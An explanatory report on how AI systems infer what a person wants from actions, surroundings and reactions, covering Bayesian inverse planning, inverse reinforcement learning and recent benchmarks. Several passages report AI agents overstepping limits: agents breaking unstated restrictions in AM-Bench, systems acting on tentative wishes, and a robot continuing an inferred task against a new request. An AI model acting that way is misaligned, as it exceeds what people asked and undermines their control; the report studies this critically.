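# Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, their surroundings and their reactions to earlier outputs

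## What is being inferred when an AI system estimates a person's intention?

An *intention* is what a person is trying to bring about by acting, as distinct from a wish they do nothing about. Intention inference is the task of working out an intention that the person has not fully stated. Robots that pass tools, recommender systems that pick the next video and assistants built on large language models all depend on it, because no instrument measures an intention directly. This report calls the two parties the *person* and the *assistant*, though the literature variously calls them user and agent or human and robot.

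Suppose Alice shares a flat with a household assistant. At nine in the evening, the assistant sees her get up and walk to the kitchen. It has also seen that she keeps her cups on the lowest shelf, with the handles to the right, and her good glasses on the top shelf, where they have gathered dust. Earlier that day, it found a cup beside the kettle and put it in the cupboard. Alice now takes the cup out and puts it back beside the kettle.

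The assistant has three kinds of evidence here. Her walk is an *action*, which is evidence about what she wants right now. The shelves are part of her *surroundings*, which are evidence about what she has cared about enough to spend effort on, possibly months ago and with nobody watching. Moving the cup back is a *reaction* to something the assistant did, which is evidence about whether an earlier guess was right. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the evidence in surroundings with shoes aligned at an entrance. Someone had to line them up, so someone wanted them that way. In software, a programmer's keystrokes are actions, the language and style of the existing code are surroundings, and undoing the assistant's edit is a reaction.

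### Why instructions are not enough

Alice will often say what she wants, but she will leave out most of what she takes for granted, such as that the assistant should not empty the cupboard onto the floor to find her cup. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents on 48 computer tasks, once with everything stated and again with parts of the specification blurred or removed. With the full specification, the agents kept within the intended limits in 98.7% of runs. With the restrictions left out, they still finished the work in 77.5% of runs but kept within the limits in only 4.7%, and no run did both. An agent can hardly know a rule nobody gave it, so the 4.7% figure is better evidence of how much the omitted restrictions mattered than of how badly agents guess.

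Some requirements that people leave out of a prompt are easy to infer. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested models that are now well out of date and found that they met 41.1% of unstated requirements almost every time. That share was 70.7% for formatting, where most people want the same thing, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a weather warning in travel advice.

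Preferences and habits peculiar to one person are harder to infer. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave phone-operating agents requests like "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" together with a record of the user's past activity. The record shows which restaurant the user means, but the agent has to ask for the time and party size, which are specific to this occasion. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 91.6% on carrying out the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. In the online shopping tasks of *EComAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the constraints stated in the request, but about 70% of those that were in the shopper's profile or could be learned only by asking.

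### Stated and unstated intent in current systems

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. It classifies what each system takes the user to want along six facets, one of which is explicitness. An intent is *explicit* when the system can read what would satisfy the person directly from the expression, as with the position of a slider or a spoken request like "Tea, please". It is *implicit* when the system has to infer a substantial part of it from an example, a rough sketch or, in the extreme case, behaviour that the person never addressed to the system, such as Alice's walk to the kitchen.

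What an assistant can infer also depends on why the person left something unspecified. Alice may not care which of two identical spoons the assistant uses (Ram and colleagues call this *underconstrained*). She may want no sugar and not have mentioned it (*underexpressed*). Or, faced with a new box of six teas, she may have no preference until she sees them (*indeterminate*). Of these, only the preference about sugar already exists for the assistant to infer. If the assistant offers her two of the six teas, it helps form the preference it then records.

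The remaining facets of intent are how far it specifies the means as well as the end, how long the system carries it forward, who shaped it, and how committed the person is to it. Ram and colleagues found that nearly every system acts on whatever the person communicates, whether tentative or settled. If Alice muses that she owns too many cups, such a system starts packing them. Systems that infer intent from behaviour also seldom keep the inference in a form the person can inspect and revise, so Alice could put her cup back every evening without ever being able to see or correct the mistaken estimate that leads the system to tidy it away. The review excluded systems that mainly recommend and systems for operational control, so its evidence is firm for creative software but only suggestive for household robots or video feeds.

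### Intention, goal, preference and interest

Alice is also trying to stop smoking. She wears a nicotine patch and has thrown out the ashtray. After dinner she reaches for a cigarette.

Alice's *momentary goal* is to smoke this cigarette. Her longer-term intention is to quit, and it counts as an intention because she is acting on it. A *preference* is a ranking of options, and a lasting preference holds across occasions. Alice has smoked after dinner for ten years, which suggests that she ranks smoking above not smoking at that time of day. Her *interest* is what is good for her whether or not she wants it, in this case her health.

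*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for the intention behind an act. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have no reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. If Alice were guaranteed the pleasure of the cigarette, she would have no reason to reach for it. If she were guaranteed a life free of cigarettes, she would have no reason to wear the patch. She therefore intends both outcomes, although they conflict. The smell in the curtains is a side effect, because she would want the cigarette just as much if the curtains were going to smell anyway.

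In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates *revealed* preferences, which a person's behaviour displays, from *informed* preferences, which the person would have if they were rational and knew the facts. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI system does, partly because of addiction and partly because people who have had little learn to want less.

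Most methods estimate either a person's momentary goal or their revealed preference. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, found that roboticists use "intention" for anything from a team strategy to the choice of an object to a preference, and that most of the work predicts only the near future, such as which part a person will pick up next or where their hand will go. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a whole reward function (defined below) from observed behaviour, estimates revealed preference, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes, while variants that try to remove the effects of cognitive biases aim to estimate informed preference. No method can determine a person's interest from behaviour alone, because people can be mistaken about what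 is good for them.

Language model training tends not to distinguish between these targets. In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they pick. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026) points out that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment the same way as a superficial taste. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those things but a poor final target.

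Developers draw finer distinctions in their written guidance. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It lists immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and wellbeing as separate things for the model to consider. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, so offering only one takes the request too literally. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed, so changing it takes the request too liberally. Anthropic concedes that the model's behaviour may fall short of this guidance.

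Whether an estimate is correct depends on what the system is trying to estimate. When Alice reaches for a packet of cigarettes, two assistants can both infer correctly and still act differently. One estimates her momentary goal and hands her a lighter, while the other has learned her revealed preferences and has already bought the next carton.

### Reward functions, policies and trajectories

Researchers need terms for describing behaviour before they can calculate any of this. A *situation* (textbooks call it a state) is everything about the world at one moment that affects what can happen next. For example, Alice is on the sofa, the cup is in the cupboard and the kettle is cold. An *action* is something she can do in that situation. A *trajectory* is a sequence of situations and actions, such as sofa, stand up, hallway, walk on, kitchen, open the cupboard.

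A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every situation, the action Alice takes or how likely she is to take each one. A *reward function* gives each situation or course of action a number for how much she values it. The policy describes what she does, and the reward function is meant to explain why. The difference matters when circumstances change. If painters block the kitchen tomorrow, a policy learned from Alice's evenings still predicts that she will walk to the kitchen door. A reward function that gives hot tea a high score and effort a slightly negative one implies that she would welcome a flask of tea brought to the sofa.

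We can model Alice this way without believing that she has such numbers in her head. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) assume that people either have a hidden reward function that shapes their choices or can reasonably be modelled as if they did.

### From evidence to estimate

The usual way to get from what Alice does to what she wants is Bayes' rule. For a candidate reward function and an observed choice it reads:

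P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability the assistant gave that reward function before it saw anything. The middle term is the *likelihood*, the probability of the choice if that reward function were Alice's. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate reward function, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

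The prior can come from experience with other households. The likelihood is harder to obtain because it describes how Alice behaves given what she wants, and observing the cup isn't enough to establish that. It requires a *human model*, an assumption about how people's wants relate to their actions. If Alice tends to do what she likes, moving the cup back is evidence that she likes it by the kettle. If she reliably did the opposite of what she likes, the same movement would be evidence that she dislikes it there. Hoffman and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to train a neural network to map observations directly to intentions. This needs fewer explicit assumptions but much more data, and good data about people are hard to collect.

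The human model in widest use treats people as *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. They choose better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that rises exponentially with value:

P(c) = exp(β × value of c) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The options in that sum are the *choice set*, meaning all the options the person is assumed to have had. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 Alice chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of taking the best option approaches 100%. With β = 1 and two options whose values differ by 1, she takes the better one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

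β determines how much weight the assistant gives to Alice's behaviour as evidence. Suppose the assistant starts out 30% confident that she likes her cup by the kettle and 70% confident that she likes it in the cupboard, and that in either case her preferred place is worth 1 more than the other. Alice then moves the cup back once.

| β | Chance that Alice picks the place she likes better | Assistant's confidence in "by the kettle" afterwards |
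|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 41% |
| 1 | 73% | 54% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% |

If Alice was on the phone and put the cup down without thinking, the assistant with β = 3 has no good grounds for being 90% sure of its conclusion. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. The researchers recommend assuming a lower β when in doubt. Choices alone also cannot determine β, because doubling every value and halving β leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. The researchers solve this by giving people a known reward function, asking them to act on it, and fitting β to what they do.

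Early inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people act optimally, so it could not account for any mistakes. Several groups then arrived at the exponential, noisily rational model by different routes. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person's choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best available reward, and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin gives a lower β. The same formula, applied to two options, is the standard way to train language models on human comparisons. Horter and colleagues note that developers usually hold β constant in this training, as if every judgement were equally reliable, although cognitive biases push choices in a consistent direction and do not just add random variation.

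Jeon and colleagues also show that the formula covers all three kinds of evidence, provided one can say what the options were. When Alice moves the cup, the choice set has two options, moving it or leaving it alone. The shelves are the outcome of choices nobody recorded, so the assistant has to consider the histories that could have ended in that arrangement. For her walk to the kitchen, the choice set is every trajectory she could have taken from the sofa. The sum in the denominator then has too many terms to add up one by one, and in most realistic problems the assistant has to approximate it.

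## How can a goal be worked out from a person's actions?

Alice comes into the kitchen, where the kettle is at the left end of the counter and the fridge is at the right. The assistant can see which way she steps, but not whether she wants the kettle or the fridge. It can use *inverse planning* to work out which goal would have made her actions a sensible plan. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do.

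The assistant lists the goals Alice might have and predicts how a noisily rational person would act with each one. It compares those predictions with what Alice does, then shifts probability towards the goals whose predictions fit better.

Suppose each step costs Alice half a point of effort and she can step either left or right. If she wants the kettle, a step to the right leaves her two steps further from it than a step to the left would, so the two options differ in value by 1. With β = 1 she steps left with probability 73% and right with probability 27%. If she wants the fridge, the two figures swap. A step to the left is therefore 73 ÷ 27, or about 2.7, times as likely if she wants the kettle, and the exact ratio is e. Bayes' rule tells the assistant to multiply its odds by that ratio at every step:

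odds of kettle after n steps to the left = prior odds × e^(β × n)

The assistant's confidence that Alice wants the kettle starts at 50% and rises to 73% after one step, 88% after two and 95% after three. If Alice then takes a step back to the right, it drops to 88%. With β = 3, a single step raises it from 50% to 95%.

Alice's walk down the hallway didn't help the assistant tell whether she wanted the kettle or the fridge, because the walk was equally likely under both goals. The prior can also outweigh a step or two. If Alice makes tea nine evenings out of ten, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the kettle, and after one step towards the fridge the assistant should still be 77% confident that she wants the kettle. The fridge becomes the better guess after three steps.

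The calculation only divides probability among the goals on the list. If Alice is going to close the window above the kettle, and that goal isn't on the list, the assistant becomes 95% confident in the wrong answer after three steps.

### How closely people's guesses match

Inverse planning is also a theory of how people infer each other's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested it with short animations of a dot moving through a maze. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the dot's way. They told 16 people that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, then paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was.

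The gap matters because inverse planning depends on what the dot could have done as well as what it did. When the dot went around a solid wall, people thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal. When it took the same route around a wall with a gap, they thought B was less likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

In another experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at some earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people watched an alien make up to four journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. The researchers compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means the model's numbers rise and fall exactly in line with people's and 0 means they are unrelated.

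| What the model assumes about the alien | Goal during the journey | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In each experiment, the best version of inverse planning matches people's answers very closely, but which version is best varies between experiments. The researchers also fitted β to people's answers, and the best value ranged from 0.5 to 5, although they checked the correlations on held-out data. So the results are better evidence that people reason in roughly this way than that any one of these models describes how they do it.

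The rule of thumb does nearly as well in the first two experiments because most paths lead fairly directly to a goal. It goes wrong when the latest move fits two goals but the earlier moves favour one of them. After the dot had gone around a wall with a gap, people rated goal A almost twice as likely as goal B, while under the rule of thumb the two were about equally likely.

A household assistant could explain any path perfectly by inventing enough stops along it. Bayes' rule makes such explanations less probable if more complicated goals start with lower prior probabilities. If Alice passes the window once on her way to the kettle, she may just have wandered, but if she passes it every evening, whether she starts from the sofa or the bedroom, she is probably checking the lock. In the third experiment, people reasoned in the same way about the alien, and became more confident in a hidden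 stop when the detour was longer and when several journeys passed through the same place.

These models assume that the alien knows the whole maze. People often act on mistaken beliefs, and their actions then make no sense as a plan for reaching anything that is there. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs to the model. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, even though none appears in the scene.

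To reach the same answer, the model considers combinations of desires and initial beliefs. For each combination, it works out what the student would see from where he stands, how that would change his beliefs, and what he would then do. Combinations that make his actual path likely gain probability. If he likes Mexican food best and expected to find it round the corner, the model predicts that he would walk past the Korean truck and then return. A preference for Korean food would not explain why he made the effort to take the detour.

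Across 73 scenarios, the model's inferences correlated with the judgements of 16 people at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers removed false beliefs from the model, so that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. An assistant that ignores a person's beliefs will therefore also misjudge what they want. If Alice opens the cupboard, looks in and closes it, an assistant with a model of her beliefs can infer that she expected to find her cup there and tell her that it's in the dishwasher.

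The result for beliefs is weaker than it looks, because a rule based only on the direction of movement reached a correlation of 0.77. That rule had ten weights fitted to people's answers, and it did much worse on desires, at 0.62. The full model outperformed the rule more clearly in a further experiment, where people saw only the student's path and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, against 0.61 for the rule. Baker and colleagues left out five of the 78 scenarios they had generated for the main experiment because no rational student would behave that way, so the figures describe people's judgements of rational behaviour.

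A guess about someone's goal can match human guesses and still be wrong. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both agreement and accuracy in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. They generated animations of two shapes that push objects around, help each other or get in each other's way. There were 36 possible goals, and the researchers knew the correct answer because they had generated the animations. People identified the goal correctly 78% of the time.

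The researchers' own model runs a physics simulator for each hypothesis and compares the simulated movement with the real one. It treats each shape's strength as unknown along with its goal, because a shape that fails to move a ball may be too weak rather than uninterested. This model came closest to human accuracy and did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from 2025 that newer models have since overtaken. It struggled when two shapes competed for a single object, identifying the right goal 59% of the time, against 76% for people. In these cases, it often concluded that a shape only wanted to thwart its rival when the shape actually wanted the ball.

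### From a single goal to a reward function

A goal such as reaching the kettle is a very simple reward function, with a reward at the kettle and a small penalty for each step. It leaves out how Alice likes to get there. For example, she may avoid a creaky floorboard after nine because the neighbours complain. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover these preferences as well.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and worked out the full set of reward functions that would make a given policy the best available. That set is always large, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good. To choose from it, they preferred a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Two of their three algorithms need the person's entire policy, and the third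 works from a sample of trajectories.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives each candidate reward function a probability, as the kitchen example did for the kettle and the fridge. Each action the person takes raises or lowers these probabilities. The likelihood of an action depends exponentially on the total reward the person could still collect after taking it, assuming that they act as well as possible from then on. Because the method keeps a range of candidates instead of choosing one, the assistant can tell when the evidence is not yet conclusive.

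Another approach avoids the question of which reward function is the true one. Suppose that the reward for a route is a weighted sum of *features*, meaning measurable properties such as its length or the number of creaky floorboards it crosses:

reward of a route = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

If the assistant's routes have the same average features as Alice's, they earn the same average reward under her reward function, whatever her weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to produce policies that perform close to the expert, even though the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function. An assistant that only has to do what Alice does can therefore manage without knowing her weights, but it needs them to plan for her in a new flat.

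Many different mixtures of routes have the same average features, so matching averages doesn't determine which mixture to use. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose between them using the principle of maximum entropy. They take the distribution that spreads probability as evenly as possible over routes while matching the demonstrated averages, so that it adds no preference that the demonstrations don't support. When actions have predictable results, that distribution is the noisily rational formula, with whole routes as the options and β absorbed into the weights. When chance strongly affects where an action leads, the method needs an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on how people behave.

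To find the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess and compares the average features it predicts with the averages in the demonstrations. Suppose two equally long routes lead from the sofa to the kitchen, and one crosses the creaky floorboard. Alice takes the creaky route one evening in ten, so her average for the feature "creaks" is 0.1. With a weight of zero, the formula predicts 0.5. That is too high, so the algorithm lowers the weight until the prediction is also 0.1, which happens at about −2.2. When routes have predictable outcomes, the fit to the demonstrations has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a second-best answer.

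Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces over 12 weeks, on a road map with over 300,000 segments, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. They then gave the algorithm the start and destination of trips it had not seen, and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took. On average, the two routes shared 78.8% of the distance, and on 53% of trips they shared at least 90%. Predicting the fastest route gave an average of 72.4%, and the action-by-action formula from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gave 77.3%. The learned weights describe what these drivers did as a group, so they would not capture the habits of an unusual driver.

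The small gap between the last two methods comes from how they divide probability among routes. Suppose three routes to the same place are equally good. Route 3 separates from the others at the first junction, while routes 1 and 2 share a road and split later. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a third of the probability. A formula that works action by action gives each of the two options at the first junction 50%, which leaves 25% each for routes 1 and 2. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw because a route's probability then depends on how many side roads it passes. Whether it is a flaw depends on how drivers choose. A driver who decides at each junction might behave this way, but the taxi data fit the whole-route formula slightly better.

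Once the assistant has learned such weights, it can use them to infer goals. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group used the taxi drivers' preferences to infer a driver's destination from the part of the route already driven. The calculation is the same as in the kettle example, except that the penalty for each step is learned from data, whereas we made it up for Alice.

### The cost of planning for every goal

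To work out how likely Alice's step is under each goal, the assistant first has to know what she would do if she had that goal. This is easy in a kitchen with two goals. But the standard methods compute the best action in every situation, and repeat this for every candidate goal or reward function. The number of situations grows very quickly. In a maze where each key opens one door and then disappears, every combination of position, keys and doors is a separate situation, and even a small maze has about 100,000 of them.

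*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduced the computation by modelling a person who plans in stages rather than knowing the best plan from the start. The simulated person looks ahead for a limited and partly random amount of time, picks a promising place to get to, walks there and plans again. The program observing them can also plan only a short way ahead. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each new action, it extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the action and drops the poor ones. It also occasionally tries new hypotheses, in case it discarded the true goal too early.

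This human model also explains mistakes better. In one maze, a character uses its only key on the nearest door and can then no longer reach the gem it wants. This is hard to explain with a model that assumes people succeed, but a person who plans only a few steps ahead could easily do it. In another maze, the character picks up one key, then walks back to fetch a second. Under the usual noisily rational model, turning back could be random movement, so the guess about the character's goal is revised too late. Eight people judged ten paths, six of which contained detours or failures. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with those of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, though with so few people this is at best suggestive.

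Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy and speed on four simulated problems. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of the actions, with the average computing time per action in brackets.

| Problem | Possible goals | Short-sighted planner | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on a small grid | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) |
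| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) |
| Stacking blocks to spell a word | 5 | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) |

In the gem maze and the server problem, the older method did no better than a random guess. Its planning step had not finished after 250,000 rounds of computation, which took about five hours on the server problem. On the small taxi grid, where planning for everything in advance takes little computation, the older method was faster and more accurate than the newer one.

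The older method does worse on the larger problems because it needs more computation, not because its model of people is worse. The researchers also ran a version of it that was given the test paths in advance, so it could plan for the right situations. No real assistant could have this information, but with it the older method was more accurate than the new one after three-quarters of the actions on all four problems. After only a quarter of the actions, the new method was still more accurate on three of the four, and an assistant needs an early answer to help in time.

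The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers generated the imperfect paths with the same short-sighted planner that the method assumes. In a fairer test, using paths from five real people, the method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% with the blocks. That is a good result for a model with no data about those people, though there were only three gems or five words to choose from.

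### Language models and a person's history

In all of this work, the researchers wrote the list of goals, but nobody can list everything Alice might be doing on her laptop. Language models can use the context to suggest in plain words what a person might want. Their general knowledge of what people usually want in a given situation can also serve as a rough prior when the assistant knows nothing about the person. When it does know something, the person's own history is a better prior.

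*IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines suggested goals with a person's history. Suppose Alice highlights the name of a chemical in an article. She may want a definition, a comparison with similar chemicals or the story of its discovery, and the highlight fits all three. IntPro, a small language model, can answer straight away or check her history first. If it checks, it writes one or more candidate explanations, each stating what she did, what she may have wanted and which clue suggests it. It then searches her records for similar explanations. A search for "wants to know where this idea came from" can find an evening when she asked the same kind of question about cheese, whereas a search for the highlighted text alone would mostly find other articles about chemicals.

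The model has to learn when to search the history. During training it attempts each example eight times, sometimes with a search and sometimes without, and earns a reward for correct answers. A second reward depends on how many of the eight were right. If six were right, the example is easy, and searching earns more reward on average only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. If only two were right, searching earns more even if it lowers that chance by up to 25 points, which encourages the model to try searching on examples it keeps getting wrong.

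Liu and colleagues tested this on passages readers had highlighted, dialogue from scripted characters, and posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. These are the results for their best model, which has four billion parameters, a small number by current standards.

| Use of the person's history | Highlights (12 intents) | Dialogue (30 intents) | Weibo posts (7 intents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
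| Always | 45.4% | 66.9% | 77.2% |
| The model decides | 51.5% | 69.7% | 79.6% |
| Perfect choice each time | 57.5% | 76.5% | 85.6% |

Always consulting the history made the model worse at highlights and slightly worse at dialogue. People do not always want what they wanted last time. The history helped in one example, where "You are really good" could have been sarcastic, but four earlier remarks in which the same character gave praise led the model to read it correctly as praise. The history misled the model in another example, where a character advised "Just do nothing" and the model took this for opposition because the character's earlier remarks were full of denials. When the model could decide whether to search the history, it did so for only 12% of highlights but 45% of Weibo posts, probably because people tend to post for the same few reasons.

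IntPro also did better than Gemini-3-flash, a much larger general model, which reached 40.2% on highlights even with the history. But IntPro had trained on hundreds or thousands of examples with these exact labels, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model understands people better. The more useful finding is that history also helped the general model, most of all on Weibo posts, where it raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.7%.

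The history in these tests was unusually helpful because every past record was labelled with the correct intent. A real assistant would have to label its records with its own guesses, and a wrong guess could cause later errors. IntPro also chooses its final answer from a fixed list of intents, so the language model generates explanations but does not add new kinds of goal.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers a person's goals without choosing from a fixed list. It observes whatever the person does on their computer, for instance through screenshots. A language model turns these observations into plain-language statements about the person, each with a confidence score. From messages with a friend, for example, it can infer that someone is preparing to attend a wedding. When new evidence arrives, the system looks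 up related statements and revises them. The researchers also built an assistant that uses these statements to suggest tasks and carry out some of them without being asked.

They found the statements accurate and the confidence scores well calibrated: statements with higher scores were right more often. In our calculation for Alice in the kitchen, anyone who doubts the 95% can check the list of goals, the prior and β to find out which is wrong. A language model's score doesn't come from that kind of calculation, so it has no such parts to check. But the statement itself is in plain words, so the person can at least read it and say that they are not going to any wedding.

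## What do a person's surroundings reveal about what they want?

On the assistant's first morning in the flat, Alice is already at work, so the assistant has no actions of hers to observe. Her only instruction was to take a parcel to the bedroom. A vase stands in the middle of the hall, on the shortest route, and she did not mention it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that the unbroken vase is evidence of what Alice wants. She was living in the flat before the assistant arrived, so it is already partly arranged to her liking. She has walked through the hall many times without breaking the vase, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. People easily forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy, which helps explain why Alice left out the vase.

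### Working back from an intact vase

In the kitchen, the assistant compared goals by how well they predicted the steps it saw Alice take. In the hall it sees only the result, so it has to imagine the steps. For each candidate reward function, it goes through every past that could have ended in the present state. It works out how likely each of those pasts would be if Alice were noisily rational and had that reward function, then adds up the probabilities:

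P(present state | reward function) = sum of P(past | reward function) over all pasts that end in the present state

Bayes' rule then works as before, with the present state in place of the observed choice.

Suppose Alice either cares about the vase or doesn't, and the assistant starts with even odds. If she doesn't care, the vase stays intact with probability 0.5 each time she crosses the hall. If she does, the probability is 0.95, because she could still break it by accident.

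| Crossings so far | Chance of an intact vase if she cares | Chance if she doesn't | Assistant's confidence that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 25% | 78% |
| 5 | 77% | 3% | 96% |

If the vase were in pieces after five crossings, the assistant's confidence would fall to 19%. An intact vase is evidence only if Alice had a real chance of breaking it. If it stood in a corner that no route passes, it would be intact under both hypotheses, and the estimate would stay at 50% however long she had lived there.

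The assistant also has to know something about the past. If it thinks there is an equal chance that Alice has crossed the hall five times and that the vase arrived this morning, seeing the vase intact raises its confidence to only 63%.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, handles more than two candidate rewards by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. Like maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, it adjusts the weights step by step, but it uses every possible past as a demonstration and counts more probable pasts more heavily.

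The algorithm needs a list of features and a complete description of how the world works. If that description left out that vases break when someone walks into them and never mend themselves, the algorithm could not infer whether Alice's actions explained why a vase was intact.

### Six tests in small simulated rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in rooms made of a few squares. In most of them, the robot's instructions left out something Alice wanted. The robot planned to maximise the sum of the instructed reward and the inferred one. For comparison, the researchers also tested two methods that discourage side effects without inferring anything about Alice. One penalises any change to the room's features, and the other penalises the robot for making situations harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

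| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost possibilities | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the instructions say so | Passes | Passes only if the penalty is small | Passes only if the penalty is small | Passes |
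| Train needs a battery, and the instructions don't say so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The toy train moves along its track whatever Alice wants, so the inference method put no weight on the train's position. The method can ignore changes that nobody intended only because it has a model of how the train moves. A robot penalised for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

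In the apple test, the basket was empty at first and later held two apples. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, so the robot kept picking them. Neither penalty could produce this behaviour, because a penalty can only discourage a robot from changing things. Shah and colleagues are not sure the behaviour is desirable, since a robot might continue a task it has inferred when Alice has asked for something else.

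The battery tests show that a robot can do the right thing with a partly wrong reward function. One of two batteries is gone and the train is running. Alice may have wanted the train to run, or she may have wanted to get rid of batteries, and the room looks much the same either way. The algorithm inferred a reward function that included both goals. The robot then put the last battery in the train, as Alice would have liked. In a flat with a smoke alarm, however, the same reward function might lead it to throw out the spare batteries.

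The inference method failed when the vase was far away. None of Alice's sensible routes passed the vase, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked straight through it. The algorithm produces only one best set of weights, so a weight near zero can mean either that she doesn't mind or that there is no evidence that she does. The assistant in our calculation would put the chance that she minds at 50% and could decide to be careful. A penalty on change protects the vase here because the penalty doesn't depend on where Alice walked.

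The researchers designed these rooms to bring out particular strengths and weaknesses, so five passes out of six is not an estimate of how often the method would work in a real flat.

### An unknown past

In those tests, the algorithm knew where Alice had started. A real assistant would seldom know this, so Shah and colleagues also ran the tests with every starting state equally likely. The algorithm then gave somewhat less weight to keeping the nearby vase intact, because in many of the possible pasts Alice never had a chance to break it. But the robot now avoided the far-away vase too. If Alice had started at the door the robot was heading for, her shortest route would have gone through that vase, so the fact that it was intact became evidence that she didn't want it broken.

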